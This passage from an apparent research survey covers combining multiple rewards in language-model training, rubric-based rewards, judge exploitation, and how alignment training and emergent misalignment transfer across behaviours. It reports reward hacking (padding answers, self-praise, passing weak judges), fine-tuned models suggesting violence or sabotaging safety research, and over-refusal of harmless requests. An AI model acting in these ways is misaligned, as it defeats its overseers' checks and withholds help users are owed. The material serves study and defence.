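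Normalizing doesn't stop models from favoring the easy reward, though. Liu and colleagues found that models often optimized for an easier reward whatever its weight, and they recommend granting it only when the harder reward reaches a threshold. They trace this approach, which is essentially gating, to earlier work.

A normalized reward also gives no training signal in groups where every answer gets the same score. If 2% of answers earn a reward, about 15% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures, compared with 99% if half of answers earn it. In *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) correct for this by multiplying the rarer signal by the square root of the ratio between these percentages, or about 2.6 here. Their models learned to obey a length limit in up to 65% fewer steps, with similar final performance. But the correction strengthens whichever reward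 gives a signal less often, whether or not that reward is more important.

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the sum of rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. A wrong answer that is short and well formatted earns two of the three points, and once such answers fill most groups of sampled answers, the model has few correct ones to learn from.

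One remedy is to keep adjusting the weights, raising those of rewards that are low, unstable or no longer improving. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 56% before training, 38% after training with fixed equal weights and 61% with adaptive ones. But the format score was lower with adaptive weights, at 70 compared with 94 for fixed ones.

GDPO with fixed weights reached 53% in the same experiments, so normalizing prevented most of the damage there, but it didn't help at all in the brevity experiment. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues allowed up to 3,000 tokens, enough for correct solutions, whereas a 200-token limit rules many of them out.

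The choice of weights mattered much less when the rewards were highly correlated. With ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence as the rewards, Qwen3-4B's average score rose from 57.9 to 78.9 with fixed weights and to 79.5 with adaptive weights. ArmoRM also supplied the final scores, so part of this rise may be overoptimization.

### What one reward can buy from another

Suppose a model can answer a question at length or briefly. Long answers never earn the brevity reward and short ones always do. The table shows how often short answers must be right to earn more on average than long ones:

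| Rule | Long answers right 50% of the time | Long answers right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Never | Never |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | Over 39% | Never |
| Each reward normalized | Never | Never |
| Lower of the two | Over 0% | Over 0% |
| Gating, *λ* = 1 | Over 25% | Over 5% |
| Gating, *λ* = 0.25 | Over 40% | Over 8% |

"Never" means that short answers win even if they are always wrong. In the weighted sum, brevity is worth about 11 percentage points of accuracy on every question. That may be a reasonable trade on a question the model gets right half the time, but on a harder one it rewards giving up entirely. Normalizing doesn't help, because brevity separates short answers from long ones perfectly while correctness separates them only partly, so the normalized difference in brevity is always larger.

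Under gating, the accuracy a model can give up for brevity is a share of the accuracy it already has. With *λ* = 1, that share can be as large as half, which is still a lot, and a smaller *λ* reduces it. In practice, *λ* mattered little. When Li and colleagues varied it from 0.25 to 4 on Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy stayed between 25% and 28%, compared with 31% with a reward for correctness alone.

A constraint sets a minimum level for a metric instead of a rate for trading it against the others. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the usual form, which maximizes one main objective while requiring a minimum level of each of the others. If the minimum applies to brevity, the model has to reach it no matter how much accuracy it loses. A developer who mainly cares about accuracy could instead set a minimum for accuracy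 and maximize brevity, so that the model could sacrifice accuracy for brevity only down to that minimum.

Worst-case rules make more sense when rewards are graded. If an answer scores 9 for accuracy and 4 for clarity, its reward is 4, and further gains in accuracy can't make up for the lack of clarity. Zheng and colleagues mention a softer version, which emphasizes the lowest score without ignoring the others. This approach suits cases where an answer must be good in every respect to be useful, provided the model produces such answers often enough to learn from them.

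Gating requires the developer to choose one primary reward, and it works only as well as that reward. If a wrong answer passes the correctness check, gating rewards it, and doubles the reward if the answer is short. Li and colleagues suggest training briefly on each reward alone and choosing as primary the one that changes the model least, since learning to exploit a reward usually moves the model far from its normal behavior. This method picked correctness in every setting they tested, but a reward can also change a model very little because it favors mistakes the model already makes.

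## Does a long list of criteria add up to quality?

A long list of criteria captures quality only up to a point. Training a language model against a list of explicit criteria can give better answers than training it against one overall score, but with enough training the model can meet more and more criteria while its answers get worse.

Developers use long lists of criteria because a program can't check the answers to many questions. Gating works well in mathematics, where correctness can be the primary reward, but medical advice needs a judge. In rubric-based training, the judge grades each answer against a rubric specific to that question.

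### Rubrics as rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, working from reference answers. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average. A judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the answer earns

reward = total weight of the criteria it meets / total weight of all the criteria

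Some rubrics also give faults a negative weight. An answer then earns the absolute value of that weight by avoiding the fault.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. Its seven criteria have a total weight of 5.3, and recommending the right dose for the first four hours has a weight of 1.0. An answer that gets this dose wrong but meets every other criterion still earns 4.3 / 5.3, or 81%.

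The argument for rubrics is that they are harder to game than reward models trained on people's preferences, which tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting. Padding alone can't meet a criterion that requires an answer to state a specific dose, and a trick that works on one criterion should fail on most of the others. Developers can also read a rubric and correct it.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria that physicians wrote. Training with rubrics raised the score by up to 31% compared with training on a judge's ratings of each answer from 1 to 10. HealthBench itself uses rubrics, so some of this gain may come from practice with the format. But accuracy on a multiple-choice science test also rose, by up to 7%.

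In a smaller experiment, the HealthBench score was 23.9% with simple ratings and 31.7% when the judge could compare each answer with a reference answer. It was 32.0% with rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers, and 35.9% with rubrics based on them. Much of the gain therefore came from giving the judge better information. In the most successful method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer one score from 1 to 10, which worked better than a weighted sum of the criteria.

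### A judge that misreads the criteria

Gunjal also worked on a study of how this training goes wrong, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). It trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) grading its answers. A panel of three more capable models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded answers on the same criteria but played no part in training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

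Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel judges reject. With the weak judge, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise under the weak judge.

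The rate wouldn't be zero even if the model exploited nothing, because an error-prone judge sometimes credits a criterion by mistake, and these mistakes make up more of the new credits as real improvements run out. But mistakes alone wouldn't keep raising the training judge's score, which kept rising after the panel's score leveled off. The HealthBench results also suggest exploitation. Under the weak judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, while under the strong judge it ended at 0.316.

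The judge gave credit wrongly in three ways, each about equally often. It credited a whole criterion when the answer met only part of it, credited a point that the answer only implied, or accepted a statement on the same topic in place of the specific claim. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but only about a seventh as many. Splitting criteria that contain an "and" might prevent some mistakes of the first kind.

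Since three expensive judges are impractical for most developers, Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the self-internalization gap, a warning sign that needs no judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, then scores the same answers without the rubric. The gap is the average change in log-probability per token. A gap of −0.10 means a typical token is about 10% less likely without the rubric, and a gap near zero means the model already writes much the same way without the rubric as with it.

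Under the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. The training judge's score gave no such signal to stop. However, the gap can't be used to find what a rubric omits, because it is measured against an answer written to satisfy that rubric.

In this experiment, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when its prompt included the medical rubrics and 0.25 when it didn't. Training against the weak judge never raised the lower score above 0.38. The untrained model could therefore meet most of the criteria when the prompt included them, but it had no way to predict which points a hidden rubric would reward. One easy way to cover those points is to mention as much as possible.

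### A rubric that leaves qualities out

A better judge doesn't solve this second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model with the final medical model from the strong judge's run. When the panel's three models used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When they compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, were:

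| | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The judges had instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but different instructions might have produced a smaller decline.

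The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% to being correct or avoiding faults. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than every way it could be misleading or long-winded. During training, the share of content criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met for correctness and avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers increased the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Meeting more content criteria was associated with more false claims, but not with a higher proportion of false claims.

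This resembles the theorem about omitted attributes, except that the rubrics included correctness but gave it too little weight. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once and didn't test whether rebalancing the rubrics would prevent the decline.

Together, the two failures can lower overall quality. In a comparison of all four runs, it fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak judge, and by 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong one. The decline was smaller, at 0.24 points, when the judges compared the medical model trained with the strong judge to the untrained model on HealthBench questions. The greater weight that HealthBench's rubrics give to avoiding faults can't explain this smaller decline, because the model never trained on those rubrics and the judges didn't use them for these ratings.

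*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) separates the two failures by having one judge grade the same answers on two sets of criteria. Training on a sum of criteria raised the model's score for coverage by 5 points. Its score for appropriateness, on physicians' criteria not used in training, fell by 28 points, to less than half its starting level. Since the judge was the same, the difference must come from the criteria. After training, the model wrote four times as much, and its answer to "My baby has a fever" ran to more than 10,000 characters and failed both physicians' criteria.

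The damage isn't universal, though. In the same study, two judges working without a rubric disagreed about which model was better at science, but both preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing, perhaps because longer, more complete answers are more welcome in those areas.

Developers have begun to work on the rubrics themselves. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training starts, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training in response to the model's errors.

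### Which flaws a model finds first

An ordinary judge has many flaws at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built a test environment called CHERRL, in which they add a known flaw:

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if the answer has a certain feature and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues tried four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a particular format. They tested each on medical questions and on a test of following instructions. A model with 4 billion parameters learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases. In the other two, the feature was probably too rare for the model to discover.

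The table gives the training step at which exploitation began. The odds ratio, which comes from the first 60 steps, compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers. Self-praise, for example, had an odds ratio of 0.53, meaning its odds were about half as high in good answers as in poor ones.

| Task | Feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Blessings | 1.02 | Step 68 |
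| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

Within each task, the model found features sooner when they were more common in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training encourages these features along with the good answers, and the model then discovers that they earn a bonus. This comes from only six runs, but if the pattern holds, it is a problem for anyone who screens metrics by their correlation with quality, because the features that look most harmless before training are the ones a model will exploit first.

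A flaw discovered late still did harm. On a separate test of following instructions, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a bonus for self-praise, and 23.7 after training with one. Comparing early and late answers made the exploitation easier to notice. An AI agent that did this detected it in all six runs, while a monitor that examined each step separately missed it in three.

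### Errors among the best answers

Some errors in the reward matter more than others because training concentrates a model on the answers that score highest. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a simplified setting where the true quality of the starting model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The reward ranks some answers wrongly, but its scores are also spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a KL penalty of strength *β*, the optimal trained model multiplies the starting probability of an answer with reward *r* by a factor proportional to e^(*r*/*β*). A weaker penalty therefore shifts more of the model's answers toward the highest rewards.

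Suppose one judge ranks the better half of answers in exactly the reverse order, and another does this to the worse half. The formula in *Chasing the Tail* gives the following average true quality:

| | *β* = 1 | *β* = 0.3 | *β* = 0.1 | *β* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ranking | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Worse half reversed | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Better half reversed | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

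The two faulty judges, one wrong about poor answers and the other about good ones, work almost equally well under light optimization. Under hard optimization, mistakes about poor answers stop mattering, while mistakes about good answers produce the familiar pattern in which quality rises and then falls.

Rubrics are less reliable for comparing two good answers, because both often meet the same criteria. Zhang and colleagues tested rubric scores against the preferences of GPT-4.1, which they treated as correct. Rubrics based on the question alone picked the answer GPT-4.1 preferred in 66.2% of pairs of weaker answers but in only 40.3% of pairs of stronger ones. Ties counted as mistakes, so the second figure isn't necessarily worse than guessing.

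Their remedy is to show a language model two excellent answers and have it add criteria that distinguish them. In one medical case, two answers tied until the model added a criterion about mentioning urgent imaging. With four such comparisons, agreement on strong answers rose to between 47.9% and 49.2%. On medical questions, the trained model's win rate against a stronger model rose from 21.7% to as much as 34.4%, and the decline set in much later.

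GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged these comparisons, so the gains may partly reflect its own biases. But the score on HealthBench, whose criteria were written by physicians, also rose from 0.30 to 0.35. A new criterion that rewards mentioning something can still encourage long answers, so this method could worsen the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

### Dropping criteria at random

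*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy that uses fewer resources, ignoring a random part of each rubric at every training step. The remaining criteria are the same for every answer to a question, so the scores stay comparable.

The researchers first measured the problem on an 8-billion-parameter model. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini (the training judge) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (the gold judge) graded the model's answers to the hardest HealthBench questions. The gold judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. On the training questions, the average reward reached about 98%.

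| | Medical peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 30% of criteria dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| 50% of criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline in the gold score but barely changed the peak. A developer who can run a gold judge regularly would do better to stop at the peak. In science, the peak is about 10 points above the late scores with dropout. Dropout is more useful to someone who can't tell when the peak has passed. Dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric remained.

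Dropout might work because it makes the reward for a trick that works on one criterion less reliable than the reward for a broadly better answer. Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points because it meets a single criterion worth 4 points, and another leads by 4 points because it meets four criteria worth 1 point each. If training drops each criterion half the time, both answers lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead is always either 4 or 0, so its variance is 4, while the variance of the second answer's lead is only 1. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition rather than as an established explanation.

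Dropping criteria at random during training works less well when several criteria repeat the same point. One rubric about an elbow injury in small children has three criteria that all ask the answer to explain that the injury becomes rare after about age 5. If training drops each of them separately half the time, it drops all three only one time in eight, and otherwise a model that recites the point still gets credit. Dropping the three as a block removes that credit half the time. In general, with a dropout rate of *f*, training removes all *r* copies with probability *f*^*r* if it drops them separately and *f* if it drops them together.

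In a sample of science questions, dropping half of the criteria separately removed only about 20% of the variation in reward. Yang and colleagues estimate that dropping related criteria together would remove about 30%. They grouped criteria with similar wording into blocks, dropped each block as a unit, and reported gold scores 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than when dropping criteria separately.

The smaller gains could be luck, because Yang and colleagues trained almost every version only once. The exception was a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions. With separate dropout of 50%, its average late score was 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in another, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The largest medical gain they report, 3 points, comes from the first run, and the second showed no gain. The gains of 6 to 7 points for the 8-billion-parameter model in science are harder to attribute to luck.

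### Can another judge stand in for true quality?

Nearly all of this evidence depends on language models judging other language models. Yang and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because a constant bias in the gold judge would shift the whole curve up or down but couldn't make it fall while the training judge's score rises. The argument fails if the gold judge's bias grows as the answers change, for example if it underrates answers more as they get longer.

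A gold judge can also score answers too highly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which models were trained against judges that reason before they score. The models learned to write answers that also fooled the gold judge, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test. A falling gold score is therefore stronger evidence of exploitation than a rising one is of improvement. Adding more judges gives only limited help, because even judges from different companies share many errors.

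Mahmoud and colleagues checked their judges against medical and science experts, using about 3,200 criteria in each field. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, the three panel members scored between 79 and 81, about the same as the strong training judge, which scored 80. The weak training judge was only a few points lower, at 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Yet training against the two training judges had very different results.

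A checker's accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't show how easily a model can exploit its errors, which Gupta and Joshi conclude matters more than how often the errors occur. In one study they describe, reversing the rewards for a random 40% of questions lowered a model's final accuracy in mathematics only from 76% to 72%. In another, the checker was reliable except that it accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 86% to below 1%.

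The experts also graded answers from older GPT-4 models, which hadn't been trained against any of these judges. The experts may agree less with the panel on the long, dense answers that rubric-based training produces. Physicians could test this by grading a few hundred answers from before and after training, without seeing the rubric or knowing which model wrote each answer.

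## Does training on some good traits improve the others?

Training an AI model to behave well in some situations often improves its behavior in others, but the improvement is uneven and sometimes absent. Most of the evidence is about whether a trained trait carries over to new subjects. Researchers know much less about whether training one trait, such as honesty, improves another, such as fairness.

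Training is a stronger test for a shared underlying quality than correlation, since two safety scores can correlate across models merely because some developers invest more in safety than others. Suppose a developer trains one model only on honesty. Fairness should also improve if one quality underlies both traits, but it should stay the same if the correlation came only from developers' priorities.

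A fair test needs held-out metrics that don't depend on the judge that supplied the reward, because metrics that do would share its errors. It also needs a baseline model that gets the same amount of training, but not aimed at the traits, because ordinary training may raise safety scores by itself.

### Fifteen beneficial traits

*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes a test that meets most of these conditions. The researchers built realistic conversations around 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The conversations covered 12 domains, from medicine to creative writing, and each came with criteria for a good answer. In one, a user can't find a medical study that the model cited earlier, and a good answer retracts the claim.

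They then trained a model by reinforcement learning on a mix of 5% data from this set and 95% ordinary data. The baseline started from the same model and used the same amount of compute on ordinary data alone. On new conversations about seven of the traits, the baseline scored 0.406 and the model trained on the mix scored 0.607.

The more important result comes from 53 other evaluations, on topics including deception, reward hacking and health advice. The trained model beat the baseline on 44 of them, and the average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations and the decline on three, with no clear difference on the other 20.

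To test whether the conversations alone caused the improvement, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. That model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas rewarding the traits improved results on seven.

In another run, the special 5% consisted only of health conversations. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, most of which had nothing to do with health:

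| Evaluation (higher is better) | Baseline | Health-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Avoiding deception in its reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| General alignment questions | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment test | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference could be chance. In the reverse test, a model trained without any health or science conversations also improved on health evaluations, including some with criteria written by physicians.

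The training did not seem to reduce capability. The multi-domain model scored 4.7 points higher than the baseline on graduate-level science questions and 7.1 points higher on software engineering. These gains make the alignment results slightly harder to interpret, because a model that has become more careful or more capable in general may also score better on some alignment tests.

### Evaluations that barely moved

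Jagadeesh and colleagues don't name the three evaluations that got significantly worse, but their analysis of refusals shows where the gains were small. On the alignment evaluations, the trained model refused 23.9% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. The last column of this table compares the two models only on questions that both of them answered:

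| Evaluation | Refusals, baseline | Refusals, trained | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trained traits (average) | 2.9% | 5.2% | +0.20 |
| Impossible coding tasks | 3.4% | 1.7% | +0.22 |
| Deceptive tool use | 14.5% | 30.6% | +0.07 |
| General misalignment test | 13.7% | 17.1% | +0.02 |
| Following OpenAI's behavior rules | 13.5% | 24.1% | +0.02 |
| Anti-scheming | 27.3% | 37.4% | 0.00 |
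| Deception in reasoning | 11.5% | 17.7% | 0.00 |

The paper reports an average gain of 0.11 over 20 evaluations compared in this way, but seven of the 20 measure the trained traits themselves. The other 13 gained only 0.06 on average, and five of them gained less than 0.02 or fell slightly. This comparison is somewhat too strict because it leaves out refusals, which are the right response to some of these questions, and so misses that part of the improvement.

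Gains were also smaller on the 16 of 53 evaluations that used data from real conversations with OpenAI's models, averaging 3.6 points compared with about 11.5 on the other 37. The trained model still did better on 14 of the 16. Ordinary conversations may leave less room for improvement, or the model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

The large gain in coding also depends on the test. In a separate evaluation with impossible coding tasks, the trained model misbehaved 47.3% of the time, compared with 49.7% for the baseline.

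Correlations between existing models' scores would have predicted little of this transfer. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations and found an average correlation of only 0.107, far below the correlations that Petrova and Burden found across developers. Models from one company probably vary less in how much safety training they received, and less variation lowers correlations.

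### Several benchmarks for one failure

A study from Anthropic's fellowship program suggests that transfer depends on how many metrics the training uses. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to fix ten failures, including deception, flattery and making up facts. For each failure, the agents tried to improve a small open model on three to five benchmarks at once. Another benchmark, which the agents never saw, tested whether the improvement was real.

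The agents' score was the geometric mean of their progress on the three benchmarks, where 0 is the untrained model and 1 is a perfect score. A method that closes half the gap on all three scores 0.5, but one that closes 90% of the gap on two and none on the third scores 0, so the agents couldn't succeed by neglecting a benchmark.

For all ten failures, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Some held-out benchmarks were more demanding than others. The one for deception was a different benchmark with a new kind of incentive to lie, but the one for power seeking consisted of unseen games from a benchmark the agents had already optimized.

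Chen and colleagues also used an automated audit in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented difficult conversations and scored the model's behavior from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. In three-turn conversations, training lowered the score for prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output) from 8.7 to 2.1, but lowered the score for deception only from 7.5 to 5.7. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did just as well on deception, at 5.4, so the agents' later progress on the benchmarks may have added little.

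Optimizing for a single benchmark did little to improve results on others. For prompt injection, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it was trained for, but only 2.0% on a second benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where the model got worse. Three larger runs on jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into helping with something harmful) also showed almost no transfer between benchmarks. Some methods had simply taught the model to refuse more.

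The methods did reduce some capabilities. Scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered capability, but with only 200 test prompts, they could have missed a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the falls could be noise, but noise is unlikely to explain all ten. Scores in grade-school mathematics fell by 10 points in the reward hacking run and 5 points in the social bias run. General knowledge scores mostly held up.

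Those runs measured only one failure at a time, so they couldn't show whether fixing deception also reduces flattery. In two later experiments, agents optimized audit scores for ten kinds of misbehavior together, in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The best methods improved all ten scores, but this doesn't show transfer, because the agents were optimizing all ten and the same judge scored them all. Many methods improved some behaviors while worsening others. Of 340 attempts on the smaller model, 135 made it more willing to help with something harmful.

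The biggest conflict was with helpfulness. The best attempt on the smaller model scored 48.0, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because the model had begun refusing harmless requests. The best attempt that passed this check scored 21.6. Many safety scores can rise together because the model refuses more of everything, as with the safety benchmarks that measure strictness.

### When bad behavior spreads

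Training can also spread bad behavior. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on a small set of insecure code examples. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

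In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported something similar in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught models facts about reward hacking, then trained them in environments that rewarded cheating. The models learned to cheat. Jagadeesh and colleagues note that at about the same point in training, the models also began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research.

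How far bad behavior spreads depends heavily on the model. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets, such as bad medical advice and incorrect advice about cars. They then tested eight behaviors, leaving out questions on the subjects that each dataset covered. Their score is the share of the possible worsening that occurred:

(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

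If a model deceives people 20% of the time before fine-tuning and 60% after, the score is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. These are the averages over the 13 datasets for five of the models:

| Model | All behaviors | Deception | Flattery | Help with weapons of mass destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
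| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Larger models weren't consistently more or less susceptible. Ministral also lost 6.7 points of capability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B may have been unaffected because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture unchanged.

The answers in the training data matter too. When Domingues and colleagues trained the models on the same questions with good answers, behavior hardly changed. This counts against the simplest version of the account in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which holds that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. If all narrow fine-tuning did this, training on good answers should have caused some damage too.

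The behaviors changed together only partly. Earlier studies usually measured emergent misalignment with eight open-ended questions, and the share of bad answers correlated at 0.84 with the average change in the eight behaviors. But 68% of pairs of fine-tuned models with the same share of bad answers differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Fine-tuning on wrong mathematics produced no bad answers to the eight questions, yet it raised the deception score by 0.31 on average.

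### Personas

One explanation for this spread is that training changes which character, or persona, a model plays. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects one of them, the helpful assistant. Rewarding a behavior then shifts the model toward characters who would behave that way, so it also takes on their other traits. For example, someone who deliberately writes insecure code is probably malicious in other ways, so a model trained to write such code also learns other malicious behavior.

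Wichers and colleagues (2025) found that models instructed to misbehave during training were less likely to misbehave later, when the instruction was gone. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a similar intervention reduced the spread of misbehavior from reward hacking to other behavior. The persona account easily explains both results, because someone who cheats when asked to is merely following instructions.

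Researchers have also looked for personas in models' internal activity. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found patterns of activity that correspond to toxic or hostile characters, and that strengthening these patterns made a model misbehave on many different tasks. In a follow-up, Dupré la Tour identified patterns linked to giving helpful advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice had suppressed these patterns, and reactivating them restored good behavior.

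*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an experiment in which restoring a model's honesty only partly reduced its misaligned answers. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on the honesty benchmark MASK from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then shifted the model's activations in a direction that had represented honesty before the fine-tuning. Two ways of doing this raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above the original 56.3%, but the rate of misaligned answers fell only to 24.2% and 20.8%, a reduction of about half at most.

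### Overlap

A more mundane explanation is that the tests overlap with the training. If a model learns to admit uncertainty about a medical study, it may also admit that it can't solve a coding task, and so score higher on both health and coding evaluations. One of the 15 traits in the OpenAI study, "constraint-honest pragmatism", means pursuing a goal without quietly breaking the rules, which is very close to what tests of reward hacking measure.

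Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this overlap but regard it as part of their hypothesis, since they hoped to train a tendency that appears in many different tests. That view is reasonable if the question is whether training carries over to new situations. But their experiments held out domains rather than traits. A stricter experiment would train on all the traits except honesty and then measure deception.

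Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, make the best case that similarity to the training data matters. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test question lay from the harmful training data in the model's internal activity. The closer a question was, the more harmful the model's answer after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. They averaged over groups of up to 20 questions and used the layer that gave the best result, so the relationship for individual questions is probably weaker. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activity before fine-tuning predicts which questions will get bad answers.

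Even the format of the training data matters. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5% across the models and datasets they tested.

They also found that harmful datasets don't all change a model in the same way. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the internal directions linked to misalignment were similar after training on medical and financial advice (0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%.

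These results rule out a single evil persona that takes over in every situation, but there could still be one that appears more readily in situations resembling the training data, or several different bad personas. Overlap in subject matter can't explain everything either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers and removed any that contained numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A second model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned, although they shared no subject matter with questions about how to treat people.

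The evidence best fits a model having several tendencies that are linked to different degrees. Many kinds of bad training make a model more deceptive but hardly more willing to help with weapons of mass destruction. Training a model on a few good traits should therefore improve some others, but not necessarily any particular one.

### Where good behavior doesn't carry over

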